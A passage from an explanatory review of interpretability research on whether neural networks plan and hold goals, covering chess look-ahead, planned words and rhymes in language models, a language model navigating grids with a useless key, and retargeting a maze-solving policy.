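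This is again a mechanistic match, but with only part of an algorithm. The network computes information about the third move and uses it to choose the first. The researchers did not test whether it compares several lines of play, as a search would. They also picked puzzles in which looking ahead was especially likely to help.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network compares lines of play. In puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. Cruz also found effects of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh move's effects were weak.

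However, the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went to a different square. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single attention head had a strong effect. This partly supports the objection that apparent planning is a collection of narrow heuristics. The network seems to have partly separate mechanisms for captures and non-capturing replies, whereas a chess program with hand-written search handles both with the same code.

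Even when the look-ahead works, it does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, although the effects were somewhat smaller. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

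Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers put too much weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They shifted the activations near the end of the network to lower that weight, and the network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. So this weighting explains a good part of the failures, but it is useful in other positions.

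These results complicate any claim about the network's goal. A second output of the network estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the failed puzzles it rated the network's chances higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. As in CoinRun, the part of the network that rated outcomes conflicted with the part that chose the moves. The training objective did not cause the failures either. When the researchers ran the search that had supplied the training data, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. Shifting the activations changed something like a preference about how to win, but did not make the network play for a different result.

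### Words that a language model has planned

The right choice of word sometimes depends on a word that comes later. The phrase "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" only because the word after that is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied such cases in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of the later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. They don't consider it enough that a probe can predict the later word, because a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

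The researchers broke the models' activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one concept each. They found that features for words like "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article "an". Among the models whose mechanisms they studied, only the largest chose "an" reliably. When a model had correctly chosen "an", removing these features made "an" less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, making the features five times stronger made "an" much more likely, but strengthening random features did not.

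Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature directly raises the probability of "an" because the two words are associated. When they changed the feature while holding all the others fixed, the effect on "an" was much weaker than when the others could respond. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, including some that promote the right article. This mechanism matches that of a plan, though the plan is only one word long.

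Rhymes require longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen recount an earlier result by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The model represented that word in advance, and changing the representation changed both the last word and the text before it. In the Qwen models, changing the features for the rhyme also often changed the last word, but the rest of the line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line had.

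In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. They gave each model the first line of a couplet and trained probes on its activations at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes could predict the rhyme. They then copied in activations from a run with a different first line. One pair of first lines ended in "fright" and "fear".

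In Google's Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the line break in the best layer produced the other rhyme 63% of the time, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. In all the other models, copying them had almost no effect, however well the probes worked. Those models attended to the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme, and copying the activations at that word did change it. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the models is very large. It shows that a probe can succeed equally well on a network that uses the information and on one that does not.

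All of these plans are narrow. Hanna and Ameisen found no common planning mechanism in the Qwen models, which used separate circuits for articles and rhymes. They suggest that a model may learn to plan only where planning lowers its loss enough to be worthwhile, and that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan because the model then has to continue from its own earlier outputs. These open models are much less capable than the strongest current ones, which may plan further ahead. But a plan to write "rabbit" would be little evidence of lasting goals in any case, because the first line of the poem already sets the rhyme.

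### A key that opens nothing

A language model that acts in an environment has something more like a goal, if only because the prompt gives it one. Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and showed it grids as text, with one token per square. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from open floors to mazes.

Arghal and colleagues first checked whether the model had a habit that only looked like a goal. The CoinRun agent that always moved right, for example, would have done badly on reversed levels. They rotated and reflected the grids, and also swapped the start with the destination. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. The match between the model's outputs and an optimal policy therefore extends to new versions of the same grids, and a fixed preference for one direction is unlikely to explain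 it.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the destination in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

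If the model also had the goal of collecting keys, that goal was weak. The model reached the destination in 98.9% of the runs without a door, and about 97% of its moves were optimal, so non-optimal moves toward the key made up only about 2% of the total. The 75% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In an open grid, a non-optimal move leads away from the destination, and it also leads toward the key if the key happens to lie in that direction. The matched control, a grid without a key, was for the two-route layout.

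Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model was drawn to the key because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always override this association. The model might also have picked up the key as a reasonable precaution, in case it turned out to be useful, which would not be a sign of another goal. We could test this by telling the model that the key does nothing. If it stopped picking up the key, a mistaken belief about the key's usefulness would be the better explanation. If it still went out of its way, we could replace the key with an unfamiliar object that had the same description, to see whether the word "key" was attracting it. A model with the goal of getting keys should also give something up to get one, and give up more to get two.

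Evidence from inside the model might settle the question more directly. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On the grids where the nonlinear probe did best, a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The most likely positions for the agent and the destination were on average less than two steps from the real ones. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal if the reconstructed grid had been the real one.

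This is a sensible way to separate mistakes caused by a bad map from those caused by a lack of effort, but the figure needs a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often optimal, so many mistakes would look optimal by chance even on a wrong map. Overall, the real grid also explained the model's moves better than the single most likely decoded map did.

Other probes tested for plans. After the model had finished reasoning in text, a probe could predict its first move 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. For the first five moves together, the best accuracy was 7.3%, against about 0.1% for guessing. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which suggests that the probes were not solving the grid themselves. But guessing is a weak baseline, since routes tend to continue in the same direction.

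The interventions were less successful. The researchers copied in activations from grids where the agent or the destination was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens, which is close to giving the model a different grid, or at the token just before the answer, which is close to replacing its answer. So the destination can be read from the model's activations, but nobody has shown that the model chooses its moves using the representation that the probes read, and Arghal and colleagues leave this question open.

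### Moving the cheese

Researchers have come closer to editing a goal in a smaller network, trained to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that seemed to track where the cheese was. By changing these channels, without changing the maze, the researchers could send the network to a square they chose. On a measure of how likely the network was to follow the path to that square, changing one channel gave an average of 0.647 and changing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

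Retargeting the network in this way shows that it uses these channels, but the edit may change the network's belief rather than its goal. A mouse fooled into thinking that the cheese was in the left corner would run there, and it would still want cheese. The channels appear to hold the location of the cheese, and what makes the network approach that location lies elsewhere in its weights. Editing the channels that mark the targets in Sokoban would raise the same problem.

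In the chess program with hand-written scoring, the representation of the board is easy to tell apart from the goal. Adding an imaginary queen to the board description changes the position the program represents, while making a queen's value negative changes its goal. A corresponding edit to the maze network's goal would make it avoid the cheese or look for something else, while it still represented the cheese's location and navigated the maze as well as before.
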